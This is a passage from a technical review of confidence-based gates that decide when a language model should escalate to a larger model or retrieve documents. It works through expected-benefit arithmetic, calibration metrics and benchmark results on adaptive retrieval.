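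Whether to escalate a question depends on how much more likely the second model is to be right than the first. If escalation must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.05 to be worthwhile, a question with $p_1 = 0.30$ and $p_2 = 0.32$ should stay with the first model, even though that model will probably get it wrong. Escalation is worthwhile when $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.95$ because the gain is 0.10, although the first model would probably get the question right.

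The difference $p_2 - p_1$ is also the expected benefit. The first model is right in the "both right" and "harm" outcomes, and the second is right in the "both right" and "rescue" outcomes. Subtracting $p_1$ from $p_2$ cancels the shared outcome and leaves the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a harm.

Many developers have a fixed budget instead of a price per call. For a gate that can escalate only $k$ questions, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Signed Rescue Routing* that it should choose the $k$ with the highest expected benefit. Otherwise, swapping a chosen question for an omitted one with a higher expected benefit would raise expected accuracy without adding an escalation.

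Escalating whenever $p_1$ is low matches Chow's older rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that this is the special case in which the second model is always right.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show in Lemma 4.1 that a gate can ignore the second model if $p_1$ and $p_1 - p_2$ rank the questions in the same order. Ranking by $p_1$ then escalates the same questions as the optimal rule at every escalation rate, so it gives the same accuracy.

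In the simplest case, the second model is equally reliable on every question, though not necessarily perfect. Confidence is then enough, because subtracting a constant from $p_1$ doesn't change the order.

The condition can also hold when both models do worse on the same questions, as long as the second model's chance of success falls more slowly than the first's. Each cell in the invented example below gives $p_2$ and then the expected benefit.

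| First model's $p_1$ | Uniform second model | Second model somewhat weaker on hard questions | Second model that also fails on the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 (+0.80) | 0.50 (+0.40) | 0.10 (0) |
| 0.4 | 0.90 (+0.50) | 0.70 (+0.30) | 0.80 (+0.40) |
| 0.9 | 0.90 (0) | 0.95 (+0.05) | 0.95 (+0.05) |

With either of the first two, the benefit is largest where $p_1$ is lowest, so a confidence gate makes the best choices. With the third, a gate limited to one call gains nothing because it uses the call on the top question instead of the middle one.

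The lemma uses the true probability $p_1$, which is better than any real score. So when the two orders differ, a better estimate of $p_1$ won't fix the gate.

### Specialists, noisy labels and rare classes

Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which confidence fails, and they demonstrated each with image classifiers.

One is a specialist second model. The first model in this experiment, MobileNet V2, had trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The second, the larger EfficientNet B0, had trained on all the pictures from 119 dog classes plus 100%, 4% or 2% of the other pictures. The experiment compared a gate that used only the first model's confidence with one that used the second model's confidence minus the first's.

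At 100%, the second model was a generalist, and using its confidence added little. At 4% and 2%, it was good mainly at dogs, but the ordinary gate could still send it difficult pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the first model. The gate that compared both models gained accuracy by sending it mainly pictures of dogs.

That second gate has to run both models on every picture, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. It also needs the specialist to have low confidence on pictures outside its specialty. An EfficientNet trained only on dogs sometimes gave high-confidence predictions for pictures without a dog.

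The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the benefit from the first model's output alone, using 10,000 held-out pictures for which they knew both models' results. This gate also beat plain confidence when the second model was a specialist, especially at low escalation rates. One likely reason is that its inputs included the first model's predicted class. Even when the first model gives two breeds of terrier similar probabilities, its output still indicates that the picture probably shows a dog.

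Label noise can also make a gate escalate needlessly. If the recorded label is random, the first model has low confidence, so the gate escalates to a second model, but neither model does better than chance. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures. Trained gates gave higher accuracy than plain confidence over a wide range of escalation rates, because they learned not to escalate pictures on which the first model had extremely low confidence. Errors in a question set's answer key could cause the same needless escalation.

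The third situation is distribution shift, when a system's questions differ from its training data. The researchers trained both models on 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers of every class. The larger model handled the rare classes better, so escalating those images had a benefit that the smaller model's confidence did not fully reflect. The trained gates' advantage became clearer as the researchers cut the number of common classes from 100 to 50 and then 25.

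These results may not carry over directly to language models. Jitkrittum and colleagues cite Narayan and colleagues, who found that a small language model's confidence could predict which of its mistakes a larger model would correct.

### How much a retrieval gate can gain

The same rule covers retrieval if $p_2$ is the probability that the model answers correctly with the retrieved passages in its prompt. That probability depends on whether the document collection contains the answer, whether the search finds it and whether the model uses it. Like a specialist model, a document collection may help only with certain topics. Searching a company's product manuals may correct many wrong answers about its products but none about Renaissance painting.

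First suppose that retrieval is free and that a score perfectly separates right closed-book answers from wrong ones. The gate keeps the right answers and retrieves for the wrong ones. It is then wrong only where the closed-book answer and the answer with retrieval are both wrong, and no gate that chooses between the two can do better. In the example it reaches 70%. Under these conditions, also predicting whether retrieval will succeed would not improve the gate's accuracy.

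If the score is uncertain, whether to retrieve also depends on how likely the second answer is to be right, even when retrieval uses no extra resources. For example, a gate should keep an answer with a 40% chance of being right if the chance after retrieval is 30%.

Headroom is the most that a perfect gate could gain over the best policy that ignores the individual question. When retrieval is free, the candidates for that policy are "always retrieve" and "never retrieve". Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, prove that the headroom is then the smaller of the rescue rate and the harm rate. Write these rates as $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the accuracy of never and always retrieving. A perfect gate gets every rescue and avoids every harm, so its accuracy is

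$$a_0 + \rho^+ = a_1 + \rho^-.$$

Subtracting the larger of $a_0$ and $a_1$ leaves

$$\text{headroom} = \min(\rho^+, \rho^-).$$

In the example, that is the harm rate of 10%, the gap between 60% for always retrieving and 70% for the perfect gate. If retrieval almost never spoils an answer, always retrieving is nearly as good as a perfect gate, and even an excellent self-knowledge score has little to add. If retrieval almost never fixes an answer, the same is true of never retrieving. (Measured rescue and harm rates vary widely from one document collection to another.)

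The headroom can be larger when the budget doesn't cover every question. With only 200 retrievals, choosing questions at random gives 52% on average, because the mean benefit is 0.1 per question. The best choice still gives 70%, so the headroom is 18 points instead of 10. Dong and colleagues tested 22 settings with a budget of half a passage per question, and in 11 of them the actual gain exceeded the headroom for free retrieval.

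They also give a formula for how much of this a gate collects. Let $f$ be the share of questions for which the gate retrieves. Its advantage over a random choice of the same size is

$$f \times (\text{mean benefit where it retrieves} - \text{mean benefit over all questions}).$$

Whether the closed-book answer was wrong does not appear in the formula. It matters only as a clue to the benefit.

### Two calibrated scores and 200 retrievals

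The model in the example could have two scores, A and B. Score A puts the 300 questions that both answers get wrong at the bottom of its ranking and ties the other 700. Score B puts the 200 rescues at the bottom and ties the other 800.

Scores A and B can both be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Each assigns 0 to its bottom group, where no closed-book answer is right. Score A assigns 0.714 to the rest, where 500 of 700 answers are right, and score B assigns 0.625 to the rest, where 500 of 800 are right.

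The AUROC compares each of the 500 right closed-book answers with each of the 500 wrong ones, which makes 250,000 pairs. With score A, the right answers rank above the 300 hopeless ones in 150,000 pairs and tie with the 200 rescues in 100,000. Counting each tie as half gives 200,000 out of 250,000, or 0.80. With score B, the right answers rank above the 200 rescues in 100,000 pairs and tie with the 300 hopeless ones in 150,000, which gives 175,000 out of 250,000, or 0.70.

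The bottom groups add nothing to the Brier score, because scores A and B are both exactly right there. In a calibrated group with accuracy $p$, the mean squared error is $p(1-p)$. A's Brier score is therefore $0.7 \times 0.714 \times 0.286 = 0.143$, and B's is $0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.375 = 0.188$. A has better discrimination and a better Brier score than B, and their ECE is equal.

With a limit of 200 retrievals, a gate using score A uses all of them on questions that retrieval cannot fix, so accuracy stays at 50%. A gate using score B uses them on the 200 questions that retrieval can fix, and accuracy reaches 70%. The next table adds a score that always correctly predicts whether the closed-book answer is right, and a constant score. All four scores have an ECE of zero, and the gate breaks ties at random.

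| Score | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy with 200 retrievals | Best accuracy with free retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.143 | 50% | 60% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.188 | 70% | 70% |
| Perfect for the closed-book answer | 1.00 | 0 | 58% | 70% |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 52% | 60% |

Score A does worse than a score that contains no information. Even perfect self-knowledge does 12 points worse than score B, because it identifies all 500 wrong answers but not which of them retrieval would fix. Of the 200 wrong answers that the gate picks, retrieval fixes 80 on average, and the other 120 searches are wasted. Recalibration can't help any of these gates because their scores are already calibrated.

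A price per search has a similar effect to a budget. A gate with the perfect score can retrieve for all 500 wrong answers and correct 200 of them, an average gain of 0.4 right answers per search. If a search costs more than 0.4 times the value of a right answer, this gate does best by never retrieving. With score B, every search produces a right answer, so searching is worthwhile as long as a search costs less than a right answer is worth.

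No real score sorts questions this neatly, but one could resemble either A or B. It would resemble A if the model were least confident about obscure facts that the documents also omit. If the hopeless questions were instead about popular misconceptions, which the model states with high confidence and the documents repeat, the score would resemble B.

### When both models find the same questions hard

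In practice, a score is most likely to resemble A because some questions are hard for every model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a pattern in which the small and large models both answer easy questions correctly, only the large one answers medium questions correctly, and both fail on the hardest. Escalation therefore helps most on medium questions, but a confidence gate escalates the hardest questions first.

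Researchers tested two Gemma models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Their score measured how much ten sampled answers from the small model disagreed. It had an AUROC of 0.87 for detecting the small model's mistakes, but only 0.73 for detecting problems that the small model got wrong and the large model would get right.

A perfect detector of the small model's mistakes would have predicted rescues no better than the disagreement score did. It would give the same value to the 50 problems that the large model rescued and the 107 that both models got wrong. From those counts, its AUROC for rescues would also be 0.73.

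Bouchard gives a formula that separates the two things a score may be tracking. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the accuracy of the first and second answers, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the AUROC of the same score for predicting whether each answer is right. The gate's accuracy gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates from 0% to 100%, is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right).$$

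The first term rewards the score for predicting the first model's mistakes. The second penalises it for predicting the second model's mistakes too.

Score A predicts the second answer even better than the first, with an AUROC of 0.875, because retrieval fails on all 300 of the questions it ranks lowest. Its average gain is $0.25 \times 0.30 - 0.24 \times 0.375 = -0.015$, a loss of 1.5 points compared with choosing at random. Score B has an AUROC of 0.33 for the second answer, worse than chance. This increases its gain, because retrieval succeeds on the questions it ranks lowest. Its average gain is $0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.24 \times 0.167 = 0.09$, or 9 points.

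Bouchard then tested the idea with simulated scores for eight language models. Every score had an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting its own model's correctness. In one version, the score depended only on whether that model was right. In others, Bouchard mixed in question difficulty, measured by how many of the other seven models got the question wrong. Each cell below gives the result without the difficulty signal, then with as much of it as possible while keeping the AUROC at 0.90.

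| Question set | AUROC for the later answer | Gain over random escalation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.68 → 0.89 | 4.5 → 1.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.71 → 0.91 | 5.7 → 2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.67 → 0.93 | 3.9 → −1.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.2 → −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.64 → 0.89 | 5.3 → −0.1 |

All ten of these scores are equally good measures of self-knowledge by AUROC. Yet the gain shrank on every question set, and on three of them the gate became worse than random escalation. Bouchard chose the models and thresholds separately for each version, so the score was not the only thing that changed. Still, the drop is large, consistent, and in the direction the formula predicts.

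The penalty may often be smaller with real models. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) splits a cascade's error in a similar way, using the covariance between the decision to escalate and each model's mistakes. It reports that this covariance is in practice much smaller for the large model than for the small one, so how well a cascade detects the small model's mistakes is by itself a strong guide to its overall performance.

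This shortcut makes sense when the second model is very accurate, because the covariance with its mistakes cannot exceed its error rate. It is less safe when the second answer is often wrong. With 200 retrievals, scores A and B have the same first covariance, since each selects 200 wrong answers and no right ones for retrieval. The 20-point difference between them comes entirely from the second covariance.

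### Training a score to predict benefit

A developer can train the score to predict benefit directly, which requires running both systems on a set of labelled questions. Wang and colleagues propose training one classifier to predict rescues and another to predict harms, then subtracting the second prediction from the first. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a single network on the difference in correctness between the two systems.

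Bouchard compared the two targets with language models, using two kinds of input, a set of token-probability scores and an embedding (a numerical summary of the question and answer text). For each input, Bouchard trained one score to predict the current model's correctness and another to predict benefit, the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. The figures show how many percentage points a cascade of at most two models gained over the best single model within the same budget, first with the score trained on correctness and then with the one trained on benefit.

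| Question set | Token probabilities | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.90 → 3.89 | 2.33 → 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.61 → 6.62 | 5.27 → 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.44 → 3.02 | 2.13 → 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 7.45 → 7.79 | 6.18 → 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.98 → 6.48 | 4.65 → 7.32 |

Training on benefit gave a higher figure in eight of the ten comparisons and a very slightly lower one in the other two. The improvement was much larger with the embedding, perhaps because the text shows what kind of question it is, and so where the next model is strong, while token probabilities mostly describe the current model's uncertainty. But on MMLU and SimpleQA, a simple confidence measure, an untrained average based on token probabilities, did better than both benefit-trained scores, with gains of 3.93 and 8.22 points.

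Benefit is also harder to learn than correctness because it depends on two systems, and cases where it is nonzero may be rare. When Jitkrittum and colleagues trained their dog specialist on 8% of the non-dog pictures as well, the difference between the two models became less predictable, and their small network fitted its training pictures but failed on new ones. If the second model's success is unpredictable, the best guess is its average accuracy, so the gate again relies on confidence alone.

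Some of the information needed to predict whether retrieval will help is available only after the search. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tried to predict how much retrieval would improve answers from two models with 8 and 10 billion parameters. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual improvement on three question sets.

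Statistics about the words in the question, such as their rarity in the document collection, never had a correlation above 0.15. A trained predictor given the question and the top five passages had correlations from 0.12 to 0.50. One also given the answers with and without retrieval had correlations from 0.45 to 0.89.

The better predictors require the system to do more work before they can be used. The one with both answers can choose between them, but only after the system has run the search and generated both. The one with only the passages can still prevent a harm and avoid generating an answer, but it can't avoid the search. The comparison also doesn't show that a self-knowledge score would fail before the search, because the question-only statistics used no information from the answering model.

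## Do methods that better recognise what the model knows answer better after retrieval?

If self-knowledge helps a system decide when to search, methods with better self-knowledge scores should give better final answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on 35 methods. They found no relationship between self-knowledge and answer quality among complete systems, but a moderate one among scores that all ran in the same pipeline. However, most of the methods in that pipeline searched so often that their scores had little chance to affect the answers.

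### Thirty-five methods and one small model

Eight of the methods were recent adaptive-retrieval systems, and the other 27 were general-purpose uncertainty estimators that the researchers turned into gates. All 35 used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and searched Wikipedia with BM25, a standard keyword-based method. The test used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly ask for a single fact, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki for short) and MuSiQue require combining several facts.

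The researchers measured self-knowledge mainly by the AUROC of each method's score. They measured answer quality mainly by the share of final answers that contained the reference answer, called "accuracy" below. They measured efficiency by counting searches and model calls per question.

Five of the methods show how differently a gate can decide:

- AdaptiveRAG has a separate small classifier read the question and choose between no search, one search and repeated searches.
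- DRAGIN checks token probabilities as the model writes, ignoring common words such as "the", and searches when the model is unsure of a token.
- SeaKR estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states and searches when it passes a threshold.
- Mean entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens, averaged over the closed-book answer, and the gate searches when the spread is large.
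- Lexical similarity compares several sampled answers, and the gate searches when they differ too much.

The researchers fitted five kinds of classifier, from a plain threshold to a small neural network, to the 27 estimators' scores on training questions, and reported whichever gave the best answers. This gives the estimators some advantage, because the published systems kept their original settings in the main comparison.

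### Complete systems

The table shows AUROC and accuracy (in per cent) on three of the six sets.

| Method | Natural Questions, AUROC | Accuracy | TriviaQA, AUROC | Accuracy | 2Wiki, AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | – | 44.6 | – | 63.6 | – | 31.8 |
| Always search once | – | 49.6 | – | 61.0 | – | 37.4 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 0.54 | 49.6 | 0.49 | 62.8 | 0.71 | 45.4 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 48.0 | 0.52 | 66.6 | 0.46 | 45.6 |
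| SeaKR | 0.64 | 40.6 | 0.78 | 65.6 | 0.37 | 39.8 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 49.8 | 0.72 | 65.0 | 0.68 | 37.8 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.63 | 51.2 | 0.74 | 64.6 | 0.63 | 37.6 |

On Natural Questions, SeaKR had a clearly higher AUROC than DRAGIN, but its accuracy was 7.4 percentage points lower. On 2Wiki, DRAGIN had the highest accuracy of any method, although its AUROC was slightly worse than chance. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was −0.02 after adjusting for differences between the question sets. The researchers conclude that final answers are a poor guide to self-knowledge, which should be measured separately.

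SeaKR's result on Natural Questions is weak evidence about the value of a good score, because its gate made no use of how the score ranked the questions. On all three single-fact sets, its threshold classed practically every question as one the model did not know, so SeaKR ran one search per question and never kept a closed-book answer. Its 40.6% is therefore the accuracy of a system that always searches, and it is 9 points below that of a plain system that does the same. The shortfall must come from other parts of SeaKR, such as its prompts or the way it picks passages.

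DRAGIN can search more than once, which may also explain its lead on 2Wiki more simply than its gate does. A question that combines two facts often needs two searches, and the systems with mean-entropy and lexical-similarity gates could run only one. IRCoT, another of the eight systems, searches after each step of reasoning until it reaches an answer. It got 45.4% right, almost the same as DRAGIN and 8 points more than a single search. AdaptiveRAG, which passes questions it classifies as complex to IRCoT, also got 45.4%. DRAGIN also writes its own search queries, using the words with the highest attention weights.

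AUROC may be an unfair test for a system like DRAGIN, which decides whether to search at many points while the model is writing. AUROC compares its score with a single verdict on the whole closed-book answer. Which system answers better also depends on how answers are scored. DRAGIN beat SeaKR by one point on TriviaQA, but SeaKR wins by 59.8% to 58.4% if only exact matches with the reference answer count.

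*QuCo-RAG* (2025) argues that a model's internal signals may not reliably indicate whether its answer is correct. SeaKR's AUROC is consistent with this, since it was the best of any listed method on TriviaQA and the worst on 2Wiki. But the low correlation across complete systems doesn't show that self-knowledge is useless for retrieval, because the systems also differ in their queries, prompts and number of searches, and any of these can outweigh a better decision about when to search.

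### Twenty-seven scores in one pipeline

The estimators are fairer to compare because they used the same model, prompt and search method, and differed only in the score and the classifier fitted to it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ranked all 27 estimators by average accuracy and by average AUROC, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.65. They call this moderate and treat it as a sign that the measures are inconsistent. Compared with −0.02, however, it suggests that better self-knowledge tends to go with better answers when the rest of the pipeline is fixed.

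The accuracies behind those rankings hardly differ. The next table gives the range across all 27 estimators, in per cent.

| Question set | Never search | Always search once | Accuracy of the 27 gates | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.6–51.2 | 58–100 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.4–66.2 | 0–32 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2–31.8 | 92–100 |
| 2Wiki | 31.8 | 37.4 | 36.8–38.4 | 87–100 |
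| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 40.6–41.4 | 90–100 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0–10.4 | 97–100 |

On the last four sets, every gate searched for at least 87% of the questions, so its accuracy had to be close to that of always searching, whatever its AUROC. On SQuAD, 19 of the 27 gates matched that accuracy exactly, and the best gate answered only three more of the 500 questions correctly. A rank correlation ignores the size of these differences, so it can look substantial even when the gates are almost equally accurate.

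Natural Questions and TriviaQA are more informative because many gates there kept a good share of the closed-book answers. On Natural Questions, the lexical similarity gate searched for 58% of questions and reached 51.2% accuracy. This beat the roughly 47.5% expected from searching for a random 58%, but fell well short of the 60.8% that a gate with perfect self-knowledge would have reached. On TriviaQA, the lexical similarity gate beat both never searching and always searching.

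But even on these two sets, it is hard to tell whether a *better* score helps more. The five estimators that the researchers examined most closely had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.63 on Natural Questions and between 0.71 and 0.74 on TriviaQA. Lexical similarity had the highest AUROC of the five on TriviaQA, but two entropy scores with lower AUROCs gave slightly more right answers. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, and the five accuracies differed by at most 1.4 points. A test of this size could easily miss a small benefit from better self-knowledge.

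The estimators have lower reported counts of model calls, but partly because of how the researchers counted. On Natural Questions, they report 1.6 calls per question for lexical similarity, against 4.5 for DRAGIN and 14.6 for SeaKR. The 1.6 equals one first answer plus one more for each search, so it seems to leave out the extra answers that lexical similarity has to sample and compare. Mean entropy needs no extra samples, so its count of 1.9 is more realistic.

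### Thresholds and new question sets

A gate's decisions depend on its threshold, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024) show in *RetrievalQA* how large the threshold's effect can be. They collected 1,271 questions about recent events and obscure subjects, and kept only those where GPT-4's closed-book answer had no words in common with the correct one. They tested Self-RAG, a version of Llama 2 trained to produce a special token when it needs to search. The gate searches if the probability of that token reaches a threshold.

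| Threshold | Questions searched (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.50 | 23.0 | 10.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

The score was the same in all three rows. Zhang and colleagues conclude that threshold-based methods depend heavily on tuning. However, every question in their main test needs a search, so the only error it can reveal is a failure to search, and a gate that always searches gets the best possible result.

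The best threshold also varies between question sets. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the average log-probability of the tokens in Qwen2.5-72B's closed-book answer to decide whether to search. On TriviaQA, relaxing the threshold cut searches from 71.0% to 54.4% of questions and raised exactly correct answers from 66.2% to 67.2%. On HotpotQA, the same change cut searches from 83.9% to 72.7% but lowered exactly correct answers from 40.7% to 39.9%. Only the threshold changed in these comparisons. The system's lead over ordinary retrieval doesn't measure the effect of deciding when to search alone, because the system also selects passages differently.

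Fitting the settings to each question set helped some of the published systems in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' benchmark. FLARE, which searches when a token's probability is low, improved from 23.8% to 28.8% on SQuAD. But SeaKR still ran one search per question on Natural Questions and stayed at 40.6%.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also fitted the estimators' gates on one question set and tested them on another. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value. On this relative scale, the largest gain in the results, 9.6% on MuSiQue, is only about five more correct answers out of 500. The gates became considerably worse at identifying which questions the model could answer without retrieval, and they tended to trigger more searches.

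The extra searches probably kept the answers about as good even though self-knowledge got worse. In this pipeline, always searching came within 2 points of the best gate on five of the six sets. A gate that loses its self-knowledge and falls back on searching therefore loses very little accuracy, but it no longer avoids unnecessary searches.

The choice of classifier changed the rankings even when the question set stayed the same. Hybrid, which combined all the other scores, ranked about 11th of 27 estimators for accuracy on average with its best classifier, but about 26th when the researchers averaged over all five classifiers. The average token probability, a much simpler score, ranked about 6th either way. Reporting only the best classifier may therefore make complicated scores look more dependable than they are, especially if the researchers chose that classifier using the test questions.

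### Tests on other models

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* comes close to repeating the benchmark with newer models. It tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 500 questions from each of the same six sets. Each model stated its confidence in a first answer, and a gate triggered a search if that confidence fell below a threshold fixed in advance. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.483 with the gate and 0.467 with a search for every question. After correction for the number of tests, only three of the 18 combinations of model and question set showed a clear difference, with the gate doing better in two and always searching doing better in one.

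Near-constant searching was a problem here too. GPT-5.5's threshold sent at least 95.8% of the questions to search on every set, so its confidence had little effect on whether it searched. Gemini's gate was much more selective on the two informative sets. On TriviaQA, it searched for 19.0% of the questions and scored 2.3 F1 points higher than always searching, though the difference was not statistically clear. On Natural Questions, it searched for 45.4% and scored 4.6 points lower. The experiment tested only one confidence score per model, so it can't show whether a better score would have led to better answers.

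In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) prevented near-constant searching by making every gate use retrieved passages for exactly half the questions, so gates could differ in accuracy only through the questions they chose. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on HotpotQA, using passages for a random half gave 27.9% accuracy, and a perfect choice would have given 45.9%. Two simple scores based on token probabilities reached 32.5% and 32.7%, while two predictors trained to estimate the benefit of retrieval reached 32.7% and 32.8%. The simple scores therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random selection, and the trained predictors did almost no better.

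The ranking of the gates changed with the question set, and on 2Wiki and MuSiQue a score based only on how complex the question looked did best. This agrees with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that simple scores can compete with elaborate systems. Qian and colleagues compared the gates by final accuracy, so their results don't show whether a higher AUROC for closed-book answers would lead to better choices. Their thresholds also transferred fairly well to new questions from the same set. A threshold chosen to search for half the questions missed that target by 1 to 3 points on average, so the much larger swings in *RetrievalQA* are not inevitable when a developer has suitable questions for tuning.

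### Does reducing overconfidence help?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* that methods that better recognise what the model knows do answer better after retrieval. They asked each model to answer a question and say whether it was certain, and searched only if it said it was not certain. They then tried prompts designed to reduce overconfidence, including Punish, which warned the model that it would be punished for a wrong answer it had called certain, and Explain, which asked it to justify its answer.

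This design isolates the effect of self-knowledge better than a comparison of complete systems would, because only the first prompt changed, while the model, the search method and the prompt used after a search stayed the same. But the first prompt can change the closed-book answers and the number of searches, as well as which questions the gate selects.

The table compares the ordinary prompt with Punish on 500 questions from Natural Questions, when a neural search method supplied one passage. Figures are percentages, with the ordinary prompt's result before each arrow and Punish's after it.

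| Model | Questions searched | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with gate | Accuracy if always searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 → 71.4 | 35.2 → 27.6 | 41.4 → 52.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 16.6 → 21.4 | 49.6 → 48.6 | 51.8 → 52.0 | 53.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 25.4 → 33.2 | 46.8 → 45.6 | 49.0 → 48.8 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4 | 13.6 → 21.0 | 59.2 → 53.8 | 62.2 → 62.4 | 69.8 |

Llama 2's accuracy with the gate rose by 10.8 points. On the full question set, the Punish prompt had reduced the share of answers that were wrong but marked certain from 54.9% to 17.9%. It also made the gate search almost five times as often, and always searching did slightly better still. For the other three models, accuracy with the gate changed by only 0.2 points. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 gained 3.2 points, and the changes for the other models ranged from −1.0 to +0.6.

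More searching explains only part of Llama 2's improvement. With the Punish prompt, searching for a random 71.4% of the questions would have scored about 46.0%, so the gate's choice of questions added about 6 points. With the ordinary prompt, it added about 3.5. Some of that increase may be misleading, because the warning could have made Llama 2 give up on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Searching would then look more useful on those questions.

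Explain helped the stronger models, but mainly by improving their closed-book answers. ChatGPT's closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 6.2 points and its accuracy with the gate by 6.0. The gate also triggered fewer searches, for 17.8% of the questions instead of 25.4%. Ni and colleagues found that models relied more on a supplied document when they were less certain of their own answer, which suggests another way lower confidence might help.

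Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, report a much larger gain from training a model to state its confidence accurately. If the model states confidence $p$, it earns a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2,$$

which is highest when $p = q$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance. At that point it earns $q^2$ on average, so the training also rewards it for answering correctly more often.

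Training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.036. On five question sets, the trained model used a gate to decide when to search. It searched for 48.1% of questions and answered 41.6% of all questions exactly correctly, compared with 28.4% when always searching. DRAGIN answered 32.7% exactly correctly while searching for 76.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement over systems that search more often to better control signals.

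Their results on Natural Questions make it unlikely that the gate produced most of the gain. The baseline got 29.2% right when it never searched and 25.4% when it always searched, while the trained model got 52.4% and searched for only a quarter of the questions. Even if a gate kept all of the baseline's correct closed-book answers, it would need another 23.2 points from the quarter it searched, or about 93% of those questions right. A search method that gave the baseline 25.4% overall could hardly do that. The trained model must have become much better at answering, with or without the passages. Running it with a search for every question would show how much of the gain came from the gate.

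## Does low confidence pick out the questions that retrieval helps?

Low confidence tends to pick out the questions that retrieval helps, but only modestly. On one set of specialist medical questions, it was no better than chance even at spotting wrong answers. Confidence can still be worth using when a system can run only a few searches, or when retrieved passages often turn right answers into wrong ones. Otherwise, treating every question the same way is usually about as accurate and often faster.

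To test whether low confidence picks out the questions that retrieval helps, researchers can record the model's result on each question with and without retrieval. They can then compare a gate that retrieves when confidence is low with a budget-matched baseline, which retrieves as much as the gate but ignores the model's confidence.

### The same number of searches, chosen at random

The experiment with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 included a baseline of this kind. For each model and question set, the researchers picked as many questions as the gate had sent to search, but without looking at confidence. They also worked out the score of a perfect gate, which takes the better of the two recorded answers to every question.

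| Policy | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 |
| Search for a random selection, as many as the gate | 0.459 |
| Always search | 0.467 |
| Gate | 0.483 |
| Perfect gate | 0.523 |

The gate beat the random selection by 0.024 on average, and it did better in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Its scores were very poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.43 to 0.53, but low confidence still predicted which questions retrieval would help, with an AUROC of 0.628.

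Always searching scored higher than random selection, and the gate beat it by 0.016, less than a third of the 0.056 that a perfect gate would have added. Some of that lead came from avoiding searches that made results worse. Gemini on 2Wiki and TriviaQA, and Claude on TriviaQA, scored lower when they always searched than when they never searched, and the gate beat both policies in all three cases.

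One result suggests that the gate's choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gain. On 2Wiki, GPT-5.5's gate searched for every question, yet it scored 0.015 higher than always searching. That difference must come from something other than question choice, such as the prompts, the extra model call or chance variation between runs. The random selection reused answers from the runs that always or never searched, while the gate ran its own two-call procedure.

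That procedure probably doesn't add 0.015 everywhere, because GPT-5.5's gate also searched for nearly every question on MuSiQue and scored 0.001 below random selection there. If it did, it would account for more than half of the gate's average lead over random selection. The largest leads, from 0.041 to 0.043, were for Gemini on three question sets and Claude on one, and they are the experiment's best evidence that confidence helps to choose questions.

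### Choosing a fair baseline

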